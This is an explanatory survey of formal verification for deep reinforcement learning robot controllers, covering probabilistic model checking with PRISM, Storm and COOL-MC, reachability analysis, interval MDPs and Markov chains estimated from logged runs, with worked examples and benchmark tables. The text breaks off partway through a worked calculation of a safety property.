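# Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Robots: Probabilistic Model Checking and Reachability Analysis

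## Learned robot controllers and what verifying them means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof and exhaustive computation to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers developed it for safety-critical hardware and software, and roboticists later applied it to hand-designed controllers. Many robots are now controlled by neural networks that have learned by trial and error to turn sensor readings into actions. Engineers can learn almost nothing from a network's weights about how the robot will behave in situations that never came up in training. Two families of formal methods address this problem. Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a failure is in a probabilistic model of the robot and its surroundings. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the robot could enter.

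### From sensor readings to actions

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) worked with a Turtlebot 3, a small, cheap wheeled robot common in research labs. Seven lidar beams, 30 degrees apart, measure the distance to the nearest object, up to one metre away. These seven readings and the direction and distance of the target go into a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers in total. The network outputs scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot has no map. It takes the action with the highest score, then reads its sensors again.

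Larger robots run the same cycle faster. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) tested walking controllers in simulation for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot from the Swiss company ANYbotics. The controllers made 50 decisions a second in episodes of up to 40 seconds, or up to 2,000 decisions per episode.

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains such networks by trial and error. The robot, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The trained network is the robot's controller, also called a policy. Amir and colleagues gave their Turtlebot a reward of 3(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001 at each step, where dₜ is the distance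 to the target. They added 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for a collision.

A rare crash barely changes the average of such a sum. If a controller crashes once in 10,000 runs and otherwise reaches the target, each crash turns a final +1 into a −1, which lowers the average by 0.0002 (ignoring discounting and the distance not covered). This is a fifth of the penalty for one extra step. The reward therefore provides almost no incentive to remove the crash during training, and a table of average scores will not show it.

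Random testing also needs many episodes to find rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. It still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who runs 110,000 random episodes has a 37% chance of seeing no fall, and needs about 330,000, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing one. In general, being confident that the failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. Uesato and colleagues found falls in a median of 33 episodes by training a second network to predict which starting poses were dangerous.

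Eight years later, Ovinnikov and colleagues still describe walking controllers that perform well on average but lose their balance or knock their lower legs under difficult conditions. They built a training schedule that focuses practice on such cases. With it, 4.81% of simulated episodes on a mix of terrain weighted toward the harder levels still ended with the torso hitting something, compared with 6.19% for the best competing schedule.

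### The closed loop and its probabilities

A network on its own cannot crash. What crashes is the closed loop, meaning the controller and the robot's physics acting on each other step after step, with each action changing what the sensors will read next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of it as

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ : ε in E }.

Here x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and u(x) is the controller's output. F describes how the state would change without the controller, B describes how the controller's output affects the state, and δ is the length of the time step. The disturbance ε, such as a gust of wind, can take any value in the fixed set E but none outside it, so there is a set of possible next states. The formula assigns no probabilities to these disturbances, so it doesn't distinguish common gusts from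 rare ones.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models actions whose outcomes are probabilistic. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) verifies policies using MDPs with a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action available there. Labels such as "goal" and "collision" mark the states that matter. The MDP doesn't specify which available action to take. Once a controller makes that choice, every state has exactly one distribution over next states, and the result is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC).

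For example, a delivery robot at a busy doorway can either rush or creep. Rushing gets it through with probability 0.90, leaves it where it was with probability 0.08, and ends in a collision with probability 0.02. For creeping, the corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. These actions and probabilities define an MDP. If the controller always rushes, the probability x of ever colliding satisfies x = 0.02 + 0.08x, so x is 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. If it always creeps, the same reasoning gives 0.001/0.501, or about 0.002. A probabilistic model checker such as Storm, the tool Gross used, solves equations like these for the whole chain without simulation, up to a small numerical error.

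Requirements need a language as exact as the model. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) combines a probability threshold with a property of the robot's path through the states. Gross gives two formulas for a robot that must reach a goal:

- P≤0.01(◊ collision). Read aloud: the probability that the robot ever collides is at most 1%.
- P≥0.99(¬collision U goal). Read aloud: with probability at least 99%, the robot reaches the goal and has no collision on the way.

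The symbol ◊ stands for "eventually", ¬ for "not" and U for "until". At the doorway, the creeping controller satisfies both formulas and the rushing one violates both. A model checker can also return the probability itself, so an engineer can see by how much a controller meets or misses the bound. A reward function cannot replace such a formula. Gross points out that it can penalise collisions, but it only trades them off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability.

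### Reachable sets and the three possible verdicts

Reachability analysis usually starts from the description without probabilities. The engineer picks an initial set, such as every position within ten centimetres of a charging dock, and a horizon, which is the number of steps or seconds to cover. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time from any start in the initial set. If no reachable set up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, no start in the initial set leads to a crash within the horizon. Akinwande and colleagues call this the avoid property and pair it with a reach property, which requires every run to enter a goal set before the horizon ends.

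Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and usually other states too. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) enclose the states in boxes and propagate the boxes through the controller and the robot's dynamics. They also enclose every state the robot passes through between two decisions, because a robot can hit a post between sensor readings.

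Bounding each neuron separately can make the output bounds loose. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, two neurons that each copy the input, and an output that subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but separate bounds of 0 to 1 on each neuron give an output range of −1 to 1. If the output must stay below 0.6, the network meets the requirement but the method can't prove it. Splitting the input range in half shrinks the output range to −0.5 to 0.5 on each half, which is enough to prove the requirement. Branch-and-bound, a central technique in many current verifiers, is an elaborate version of this splitting.

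*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Over-approximation gives soundness because whatever holds for the larger set also holds for the smaller set inside it. But it makes the verifier incomplete, as the two-neuron network shows. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining what networks compute, describes the outcome as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

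A verification attempt can end in three ways. The tool may prove the property, refute it with a counterexample (a concrete input or starting state that leads to a violation), or return an inconclusive result. An enclosure that overlaps the unsafe states is inconclusive, but it is easily misread as a refutation. The overlap may consist entirely of states the robot can never enter. As Kresse and colleagues point out, failure to certify a controller does not mean that the controller is unsafe. A result is also inconclusive when the tool runs out of time, as happened with 9.6% of the 4,680 queries that Amir and colleagues ran with a limit of 12 hours each.

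Searching for counterexamples without attempting a proof takes much less computation, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) class it separately as falsification in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A search that finds no counterexamples does not prove that none exist. In tests by Amir and colleagues, a standard gradient-based search found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that their verifier found.

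### One step or many

A verifier can check a single decision by the network or the robot's whole run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls these step-wise and multi-step verification and illustrates both with a robot that navigates by lidar.

In their step-wise example, an obstacle stands straight ahead. The input region contains the sensor readings for that situation and, to allow for noise, all readings within a fixed amount of them in every component. The network outputs a score for each action, y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right. The controller passes if the larger of y₁ and y₂ exceeds y₀ everywhere in the region, so that it never drives forward. The check needs no model of the robot's physics, and any ordinary network verifier can attempt it.

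The multi-step example places the same robot in a known environment with a set of starting states. The requirement is that the robot does not enter a collision state at any later time, whichever of those states it starts from. Checking this requires a model of how the robot moves and where the obstacles are, and the analysis takes more computation as the time horizon grows.

Amir and colleagues asked both kinds of question in 2022. They trained 780 Turtlebot controllers, all with a success rate of at least 96% during training, and ran three step-wise collision checks on each. For 752 of them, the verifier found sensor readings that would make the robot drive into an obstacle although another direction was free. This count includes every controller for which such a reading exists, even though the reading may be very unusual in practice.

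The remaining 28 controllers passed every collision check. Amir and colleagues then looked for loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, either alternating left and right or going full circle in twelve turns of 30 degrees. They could encode several steps without a map because the turning angle matches the spacing of the lidar beams. After a turn, six of the seven old readings reappear one place over, and only one reading is new. Of the 28 controllers, 26 could enter such a loop, in which no single turn is unsafe but the robot never reaches its target. That left only two of the original 780 controllers that passed all six checks. The networks were tiny and the loops short. Closed-loop tools have since advanced, and Akinwande and colleagues now propagate bounds through the controller and physics together, over the whole horizon, on graphics processors.

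Step-wise checks can miss crashes as well. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that is already too fast to brake in time. As an illustration, suppose the step-wise requirement is to brake fully whenever an obstacle is within 20 metres, and the controller provably does so. The car reaches that distance at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. It passes the check and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. The controller's mistake was driving too fast before the obstacle came within 20 metres, when the requirement did not yet apply.

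Step-wise checking would suffice if we knew every state from which a crash is unavoidable, because we could then check that no single step enters one. Kresse and colleagues call these states the losing set. But finding this set is itself a multi-step problem, and for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can compute it exactly.

Small risks also add up. If a walking robot makes 50 decisions a second, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fall, it makes 180,000 decisions in an hour and has about a 16% chance of falling at least once. Marzari and colleagues warn of a related effect that doesn't depend on chance, in which a controller can withstand sensor noise at each step and still violate safety as small errors compound over a long run.

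### Why safety is not enough

Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, call a controller "safe but unacceptable" if it avoids collisions by driving the robot in circles forever. They use dependability as the umbrella term for what a user wants from a robot. It covers safety (the robot does no serious harm), reliability (it keeps doing its job without failing), availability (it is ready when someone needs it) and performance (it does the job well). They add robustness, resilience, detection and recovery, which concern how a robot copes with disturbances and risky situations.

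These terms are not used consistently. Elsewhere in the same paper, safety means completing the mission without failures, and by that definition the circling robot is not safe. Formulas are less ambiguous. The circling robot has a collision probability of zero, so it satisfies P≤0.01(◊ collision). Its probability of reaching the goal is also zero, so it violates P≥0.99(¬collision U goal).

Excessive caution is a milder form of the same defect. Of the two Turtlebot controllers that passed all six checks, one needed twice as much clear space ahead as the other before it would move forward. A robot that cautious may never reach a target close to a wall.

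### What to ask of any result

The word "verified" can refer to very different claims. To rely on one, a reader needs to know which model, initial set, and horizon it applies to, and whether the result is a proof or an estimate. The works above differ on all four.

| Result | Model | Starting states | Horizon | Kind of answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amir and colleagues, collision checks | Network alone, with bounds on sensor readings | Every reading within the bounds | One step | Proof or counterexample |
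| Gross | MDP with stated probabilities | One | Unlimited | Computed probability |
| Kresse and colleagues | Equations of motion, over-approximated | A region | A set number of steps, or unlimited if the enclosure stops growing | Proof or unknown |
| Uesato and colleagues | Physics simulator | Poses drawn at random | One episode | Estimate |

According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, tools that propagate reachable sets work only for finite horizons, because approximation errors compound from step to step. Kresse and colleagues, however, obtain a guarantee with no time limit whenever the enclosure at one step fits inside the enclosure of the step before. Where that does not happen, a proof for 40 seconds does not cover the robot's behavior after that time.

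The question about the model is harder to settle, because soundness is always relative to a model. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows this for the network itself. It exploits differences between the theoretical full-precision network and the deployed one to mislead every sound verifier the researchers knew of. Models of the physics and the probabilities raise the same concern. Dong and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities of their Markov chain from sampled runs of the robot. The model checker's calculation on that chain is exact up to rounding, but the answer is only as good as the sample.

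## Model checking a controller against a given model of its environment

Probabilistic model checking can calculate how likely a robot is to crash under a particular controller, given an MDP of the robot and its surroundings with every probability specified. It can handle models of up to a few million states. If the states can be listed, the neural network can be treated as a black box, because the software only needs to feed it each state and record the action. This doesn't work when positions and speeds vary continuously, because the states can't be listed.

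### Building the chain state by state

A hospital delivery robot, for example, can reach a ward by a ramp or through a corridor. The MDP has five states: start, ramp, corridor, delivered and crashed. The software feeds the start state to the network, which selects the corridor. In the MDP, the robot then enters the corridor with probability 0.9 and stays at the start with probability 0.1 because someone is blocking the door. The corridor is a new state, so the software feeds it to the network too, which selects driving slowly. The robot then delivers with probability 0.95, returns to the start with probability 0.04, and crashes with probability 0.01. A run ends once the robot has delivered or crashed, so no unexplored states remain. The resulting DTMC has four states, without the ramp, because the robot never goes there under this controller.

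Let x be the probability of ever crashing from the start and y the same probability from the corridor. The chain gives two equations:

x = 0.1x + 0.9y and y = 0.04x + 0.01.

The equation for x simplifies to x = y, so both equal 0.01/0.96, or about 0.0104. One pass through the corridor carries a risk of exactly 1%, but the robot sometimes has to start over and face that risk again, so the total probability of crashing violates the requirement P≤0.01(◊ crashed).

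In every finite chain, the value of a state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. Failure states have the value 1, and states from which no path leads to failure have the value 0. The tool must find the zero states beforehand by searching the graph, because the equations may not determine their values. For example, a delivered robot stays delivered, so its equation would be z = z, which every number satisfies.

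Tools usually solve large systems of this kind by value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each state's value from its successors' values until the values barely change. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, report that most entrants in tool competitions use variants of this method. The result depends on when the iteration stops. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate this on Orchard, a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The tool gave the best strategy's probability of winning as 0.6314 at the default precision of 0.000001, and as 0.5815 when they loosened the precision to 0.1.

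PRISM is both a modelling language and a model checker. Each line of a PRISM model states a condition and the probabilities of what happens next. If the five states of the example have the numbers 0 to 4, the line for driving slowly through the corridor is

`[slow] place=2 -> 0.95:(place'=3) + 0.04:(place'=0) + 0.01:(place'=4);`

The checker expands such lines into the full model and calculates probabilities and expected costs. PRISM dates from 2001, and PRISM 4.11 came out on 9 October 2026. Storm, a separate open-source model checker about ten years old, also reads PRISM's language, so a paper that mentions a "PRISM model" may have used Storm for all its calculations. Volk and colleagues point to Storm's speed and its Python interface, which makes it easy to build into other programs.

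### How much smaller the chain is

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented an open-source tool that connects trained networks to Storm. While Storm builds the model, the tool runs the network on each state the robot can reach and passes on only the chosen action. The network's size hardly matters because the tool never analyses its internal structure. Most of the tests used networks with four layers of 512 neurons, compared with two layers of 16 in the Turtlebot controllers.

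Gross and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the taxi benchmark, a taxi on a small grid has to carry passengers without running out of fuel. In collision avoidance, a robot on a grid has to dodge two moving obstacles.

| Benchmark | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Time to build | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | about 0 s |
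| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 s | about 0 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11×11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12×12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed |

The taxi's chain has 3% of the states of its MDP. The MDP covers every combination of position, fuel level and passenger, but a taxi that follows one fixed controller reaches few of them. In collision avoidance the chain keeps 93% of the states, because the obstacles move by themselves and fixing the controller does not restrict them. The count of 1,000,000 states is 100 × 100 × 100, the number of ways to place three objects on a grid of 100 cells. The number of transitions falls from 119 million to 29 million, roughly as expected when one action replaces four. This reduction let Storm check the chain, although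 it ran out of memory on the full 10×10 MDP.

This growth is known as state-space explosion. On an n×n grid the three objects have n⁶ arrangements, so going from 10×10 to 12×12 nearly triples the number of states. A third obstacle on the 10×10 grid would multiply the number of states by 100. Adding a battery level, a door or a pedestrian to the model also multiplies it.

Storm can compress a model. Volk and colleagues stored Orchard's 44,954 transitions in a decision diagram, a graph that shares repeated structure, with 946 nodes. Merging states that behave identically removed 95% of the states. A trained network is harder to compress in this way because it is not part of the PRISM program. COOL-MC has to run the network on one state at a time, and building the chain takes far longer than checking it.

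The set of reachable states also determines which of a network's mistakes matter. In his 2026 paper, Gross had language models write the weights of small taxi controllers, without trial-and-error training, and checked them with COOL-MC. Two of the networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because the taxi never entered the states where their mistakes would have mattered. Another network, which was right in 98.4% of states, had to finish both jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than four units of fuel. It did so with probability 0, so an accuracy score over all states would have ranked these networks in the wrong order.

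A model checker can also calculate the best result that any controller could achieve, so it can show whether a poor result is due to the controller or to the difficulty of the task. In the Frozen Lake benchmark, a robot crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The controller that Gross and colleagues trained in 2022 falls into the water with probability 0.18, but according to Gross, even the best controller reaches the goal with probability only 0.822.

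### Controllers that choose at random

Some controllers assign a probability to each action and then sample one. This randomness can help when two identical robots meet in a corridor, since they may keep swerving to the same side if both always react in the same way.

The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled such a controller by always taking its most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, included every action that has a positive probability. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ is then a weighted sum over the actions,

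P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the controller picks action a in state s, and Tr is the transition probability in the MDP. In their example, the controller picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to state C with probability 0.8, and "down" leads there with probability 0.4. The chain therefore moves to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

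The method's two baselines were COOL-MC's shortcut, which follows only the most likely action, and a check of the whole MDP, which ignores the controller and gives the highest probability that any controller could produce. The benchmarks were simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway (a chicken crosses a road) and Crazy Climber (a climber dodges falling objects), along with a small version of collision avoidance.

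| Question | Most likely action only | All actions | Whole MDP, no controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway: does the chicken get across? | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: is there ever a collision? | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: is there a collision within 100 steps? | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

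In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives the result that the climber never collides, when a collision is in fact certain. The true collision probability is 1.0, likely because the question has no time limit. A dangerous action with even a tiny probability at every step is bound to occur eventually, so this result doesn't mean that the controller often takes dangerous actions. A question with a time limit, like the one for Avoidance, would be more informative.

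Fixing the controller also shrinks the model much less when the controller's choices are random. Networks usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a nonzero probability, so the software has to follow every action. In all three rows, the chain has as many states as the whole MDP. The extra run time comes from querying the network and assembling the chain. Without a network, Storm built and checked the 40,960 states of Crazy Climber in 0.4 seconds.

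Gross and Spieker state that the controller must have no memory, so that its action depends only on the current state, and that the states and actions must be discrete.

### Continuous states and faulty motors

PRISM's variables take whole-number or true/false values from finite ranges, so they cannot represent a pendulum's continuous angle exactly. Rounding the angle to the nearest degree would produce a finite model, but it would describe a slightly different pendulum, and rounding errors could hide a path to failure.

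MOSAIC, the method in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), groups states into regions without losing soundness. The controllers always choose the same action in the same state, and the physics is deterministic. The only randomness comes from faults in the actuators (the motors that carry out the commands). In the experiments, each action "sticks" with probability 0.2, which means the robot carries it out twice in one step.

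This would be easy from a single exact starting state, because each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps produce at most 128 different runs. But a useful guarantee has to cover a whole set of initial states, such as all angles between −2 and 2 degrees, and there are infinitely many of them. MOSAIC therefore builds an MDP whose states are boxes, each with lower and upper limits for every variable. This is a form of abstract interpretation, which means calculating with sets of states instead of single states.

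For each box the algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the box into parts in which the network always chooses the same action. To do so it calculates bounds on the network's output over the box (by bound propagation). If the bounds show that the network always picks an action, or never does, that question is settled. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tries again.
2. For each part it encloses all possible next states in a new box, once for the normal action, with probability 0.8, and once for the doubled action, with probability 0.2.
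3. It repeats this for the new boxes until it reaches the horizon. A box that touches a failure state counts as failed.

A box may contain some angles at which the network pushes left and others at which it pushes right. The abstraction does not keep the pendulum's exact angle, so the MDP includes both parts of the box as choices. These choices represent missing information, rather than actions a controller could take as in an ordinary MDP, and the model checker always assumes the worst one. The maximum failure probability in this MDP is therefore an upper bound on the true probability, as Bacci and Parker proved.

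They tested the method on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four. Both networks had three layers of 64 neurons. The horizon was seven steps for both systems, which would last 0.14 seconds at the ANYmal walking controllers' rate of 50 decisions a second. The pendulum's MDP had up to about 160,000 states, and 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting the boxes that looked unsafe. The splitting revealed more starting areas with guaranteed low failure probabilities, and for some starting areas the bound was zero. The cartpole needed about 75,000 states. On a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory, the pendulum took roughly 50 minutes and the cartpole roughly 30.

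### When only bounds on the probabilities are available

MOSAIC can split a box of states until the network chooses a single action throughout each piece. This doesn't work for controllers that choose actions at random, because their probabilities change gradually from state to state. Within one box, the chance of braking might range from 60% to 75%. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) represented such ranges with an interval MDP, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each transition's probability. They solved these models with an extension of PRISM, and PRISM itself has supported them since version 4.8 (July 2023).

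Bounds on the failure probability at each step compound over several steps. Suppose a robot fails at each step with a probability between 0.02 and 0.05, whatever happened before. The probability that it completes ten steps without failing is between 0.95¹⁰ (59.9%) and 0.98¹⁰ (81.7%), so the probability that it fails within ten steps is between 18.3% and 40.1%. If the requirement is a failure probability below 30%, the result is inconclusive.

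Suppose the region is split in two, the failure probability per step is between 0.02 and 0.03 in the first half and between 0.04 and 0.05 in the second, and the robot stays in the half where it starts. The probability of failure within ten steps is then 18.3% to 26.3% in the first half and 33.5% to 40.1% in the second. The requirement therefore holds in the first half and fails in the second, but the model now has two regions instead of one.

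In a real system the robot also moves between regions. The solver works backwards from the horizon, and at each step it picks the worst-case probabilities that lie within the limits and sum to 1. The upper bound is sound, but Bacci and Parker note that the lower value need not be a true lower bound, so a high result is inconclusive.

To find the limits, their method solves an optimisation problem (a mixed-integer linear program) for the lowest and highest score the network can give each action anywhere in the region, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the limits for any action are too far apart, it splits the region. A quick test on 1,000 sampled states often shows that a region needs splitting before the slower optimisation has to run.

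One benchmark was adaptive cruise control. A car with a learned controller starts 3 to 10 metres behind another car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The controlled car's speed is between 26 and 32 metres per second, and at every step it either accelerates or brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The horizon was again seven steps. To save time, the method can merge regions by replacing a new region with an older one that contains it.

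| Shape of regions | Widest gap allowed | Merging | States | Bound on crash probability | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |

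All five rows describe the same car and network, so the bound falls from 62% to 3% only because the regions become finer or fit better. The finest rectangles use six times as many states as the coarsest and take six times as long.

These numbers would be worse over a longer horizon. A car that starts 3 metres behind at 32 metres per second closes the gap at 4 metres per second. Even under constant braking, it would need a gap of 8 metres to slow to the other car's speed without hitting it, so it crashes within about 0.84 seconds whatever the network does. A bound of 3% for the whole starting region can be correct only if the seven steps end before then. A few more steps would raise the worst-case probability to 1.

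In another benchmark, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. From the larger of two starting regions, rectangles with merging gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure after 30 minutes, and octagons gave 0 after 33 minutes. The true probability is therefore zero, and the bound of 0.63 was entirely due to the rectangles' poor fit. For an inverted pendulum with three actions, the method reached six steps and a bound of 0.057 in about 70 minutes. With finer settings, it exceeded the three-hour limit.

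The number of variables is a bigger obstacle than the number of steps. If each variable needs ten slices, a pendulum with two variables has 100 boxes and a cartpole with four has 10,000. The Turtlebot's network takes nine inputs, which would make a billion boxes. Splitting only where necessary reduces these numbers, but they still grow exponentially with the number of variables. The optimisation also has to represent every neuron, so it cannot treat the network as a black box. Gross and Spieker say they prefer their own method because this approach scales poorly to networks with many layers and neurons, but their method cannot handle continuous states.

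### Work since 2025

Recent applications of COOL-MC are mostly not about robots. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, found that a trained controller let bridges fail with probability 3.55%. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) examined treatment decisions in intensive care. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model as the controller. The environment models also remain small. The largest in Gross's paper of November 2026 has 16,496 states, far fewer than the 1.8 million that COOL-MC handled in 2022, though the 2026 paper did not aim for a record size.

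Work on robots has tended not to check learned controllers in this way. According to the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), the trend is to have the model checker produce a controller that meets the specification, which avoids having to check a learned one. One of its examples is a planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) checks a realistic task in which an inspection robot visits four waypoints while its battery drains and radiation levels change. But its PRISM model describes hand-written mission logic and a supervisor that limits the robot's speed, with no learned network.

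The closest example to a realistic robot with a neural controller is an older one, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moved in two dimensions and navigated by lidar. Manganaris and colleagues describe the 2019 work that verified it, using a method that divided the surroundings into discrete pieces and assumed linear dynamics. A later version added randomness. Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption behind such discrete models "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". None of these works calculates a failure probability for a trained network on a physical robot with its full set of sensors and joints.

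Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, construct interval MDPs from recorded transitions when the equations of motion are unknown, and use them to design new controllers. Their method needs a limit on how quickly the system's behavior can change between neighbouring states. Such a limit can make the model too cautious. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that it may enlarge the regions until the model includes transitions that never appear in the data.

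### The model has to be right

All of these results apply to a model that somebody supplied. COOL-MC takes two descriptions of the robot's surroundings, a simulator for training and a PRISM model for checking, and Gross and colleagues state that the tool assumes no formal relation between them. If the floor in the PRISM model is less slippery than the real one, the risk that Storm calculates will be wrong, however precise it is.

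Small errors in the probabilities can greatly change the result. When Volk and colleagues allowed each probability of the die in Orchard to deviate from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best achievable chance of winning went from 0.63 to a range of 0.43 to 0.80. They observe that this uncertainty affects the result much more than the player's strategy does. An engineer who is unsure of a probability can enter an interval and get a range of results that accounts for the uncertainty, but the range may be too wide to be useful.

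A model can also leave out situations. Gross took six taxi networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them on a model with three jobs. Four completed all three. The other two completed the third job with probability 0 because they failed in states that occur only after the second job, where the original model ended.

*COOL-MC*, the study of bridge maintenance, defends small models on different grounds. It argues that a reduced model that captures the essential structure is enough for debugging a controller trained on a much larger one. That is reasonable for finding faults, since an engineer can test any suspicious behavior in the full simulator. But a clean result on the small model does not show that the controller is free of faults, because some may depend on details the modeller left out.

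The form of the randomness is also an assumption. In MOSAIC's experiments, an action sticks with probability 0.2 independently at each step, so three faults in a row have a probability of 0.008. But real faults often persist. If a worn gearbox makes each fault repeat at the next step with probability 0.9, three in a row have a probability of 0.162, about 20 times as high. An engineer can model this persistence by adding a variable that records whether the last action stuck, which can double the number of states.

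## Markov models estimated from recorded runs

Most robots come without a trustworthy probabilistic model of their surroundings to load into PRISM or Storm. But their engineers have logs of runs from a simulator or a test floor, and can estimate a Markov chain from a log by counting transitions. Dong, Zhao and Huang did this for a Turtlebot 3 in their dependability study, first released in 2021 and presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2022. They treated the network as a black box, so neither the network's size nor the type of sensor limited the analysis.

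### From a log to a chain

Dong and colleagues ran the trained controller and assigned each moment of each run a risk level based on the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle. They counted how often the robot went from one level to another in a single step and used the frequencies as the transition probabilities of a DTMC.

A small example has three levels: safe (N), critical (B) and crash (C). Suppose a log contains 100 steps that start in B, of which 70 lead back to N, 20 stay in B and 10 end in a crash. The estimated probabilities are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose also that a robot in N stays there with probability 0.9 and goes to B with probability 0.1.

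A robot that followed this chain forever would be certain to crash, so the model has to include the end of the mission. Dong and colleagues used a second chain for this, with two states for whether the mission has ended, and combined it with the risk levels. In the example, an uncrashed mission ends with probability 0.05 after each step, so it lasts 20 steps on average if nothing goes wrong. Let D stand for a mission that has ended without a crash. The combined chain is

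| From | to N | to B | to C | to D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.665 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

For example, the entry from N to B is 0.1 × 0.95, the probability that the robot gets close to an obstacle and has not yet finished its mission.

### Five properties as formulas

The study assesses a controller by its safety, robustness, resilience, detection and recovery. The formulas below express these properties for the four-state example, where ∧ means "and" and R is an expected number of steps. The detection formula starts from state B, and the others start from state N.

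| Property | Meaning | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | The mission ends without a crash | P=?(¬C U D) | 0.825 |
| Robustness | Of the runs that become critical, the share that still finish | P=?(◊(B ∧ ◊D)) / P=?(◊B) | 0.733 |
| Resilience | Of the runs that become critical and finish, the share that get back to safety on the way | P=?(◊(B ∧ ◊(N ∧ ◊D))) / P=?(◊(B ∧ ◊D)) | 0.924 |
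| Detection | A critical robot gets back to safety before it crashes or the mission ends | P=?(¬C U N) | 0.821 |
| Recovery | Steps until the robot has been critical and is safe again | R=?(◊(B ∧ ◊N)) | infinite |

Safety comes from two equations of the kind used in the previous section. Let x be the probability of a crash from N and y the probability of a crash from B. Then

x = 0.855x + 0.095y and y = 0.1 + 0.665x + 0.19y,

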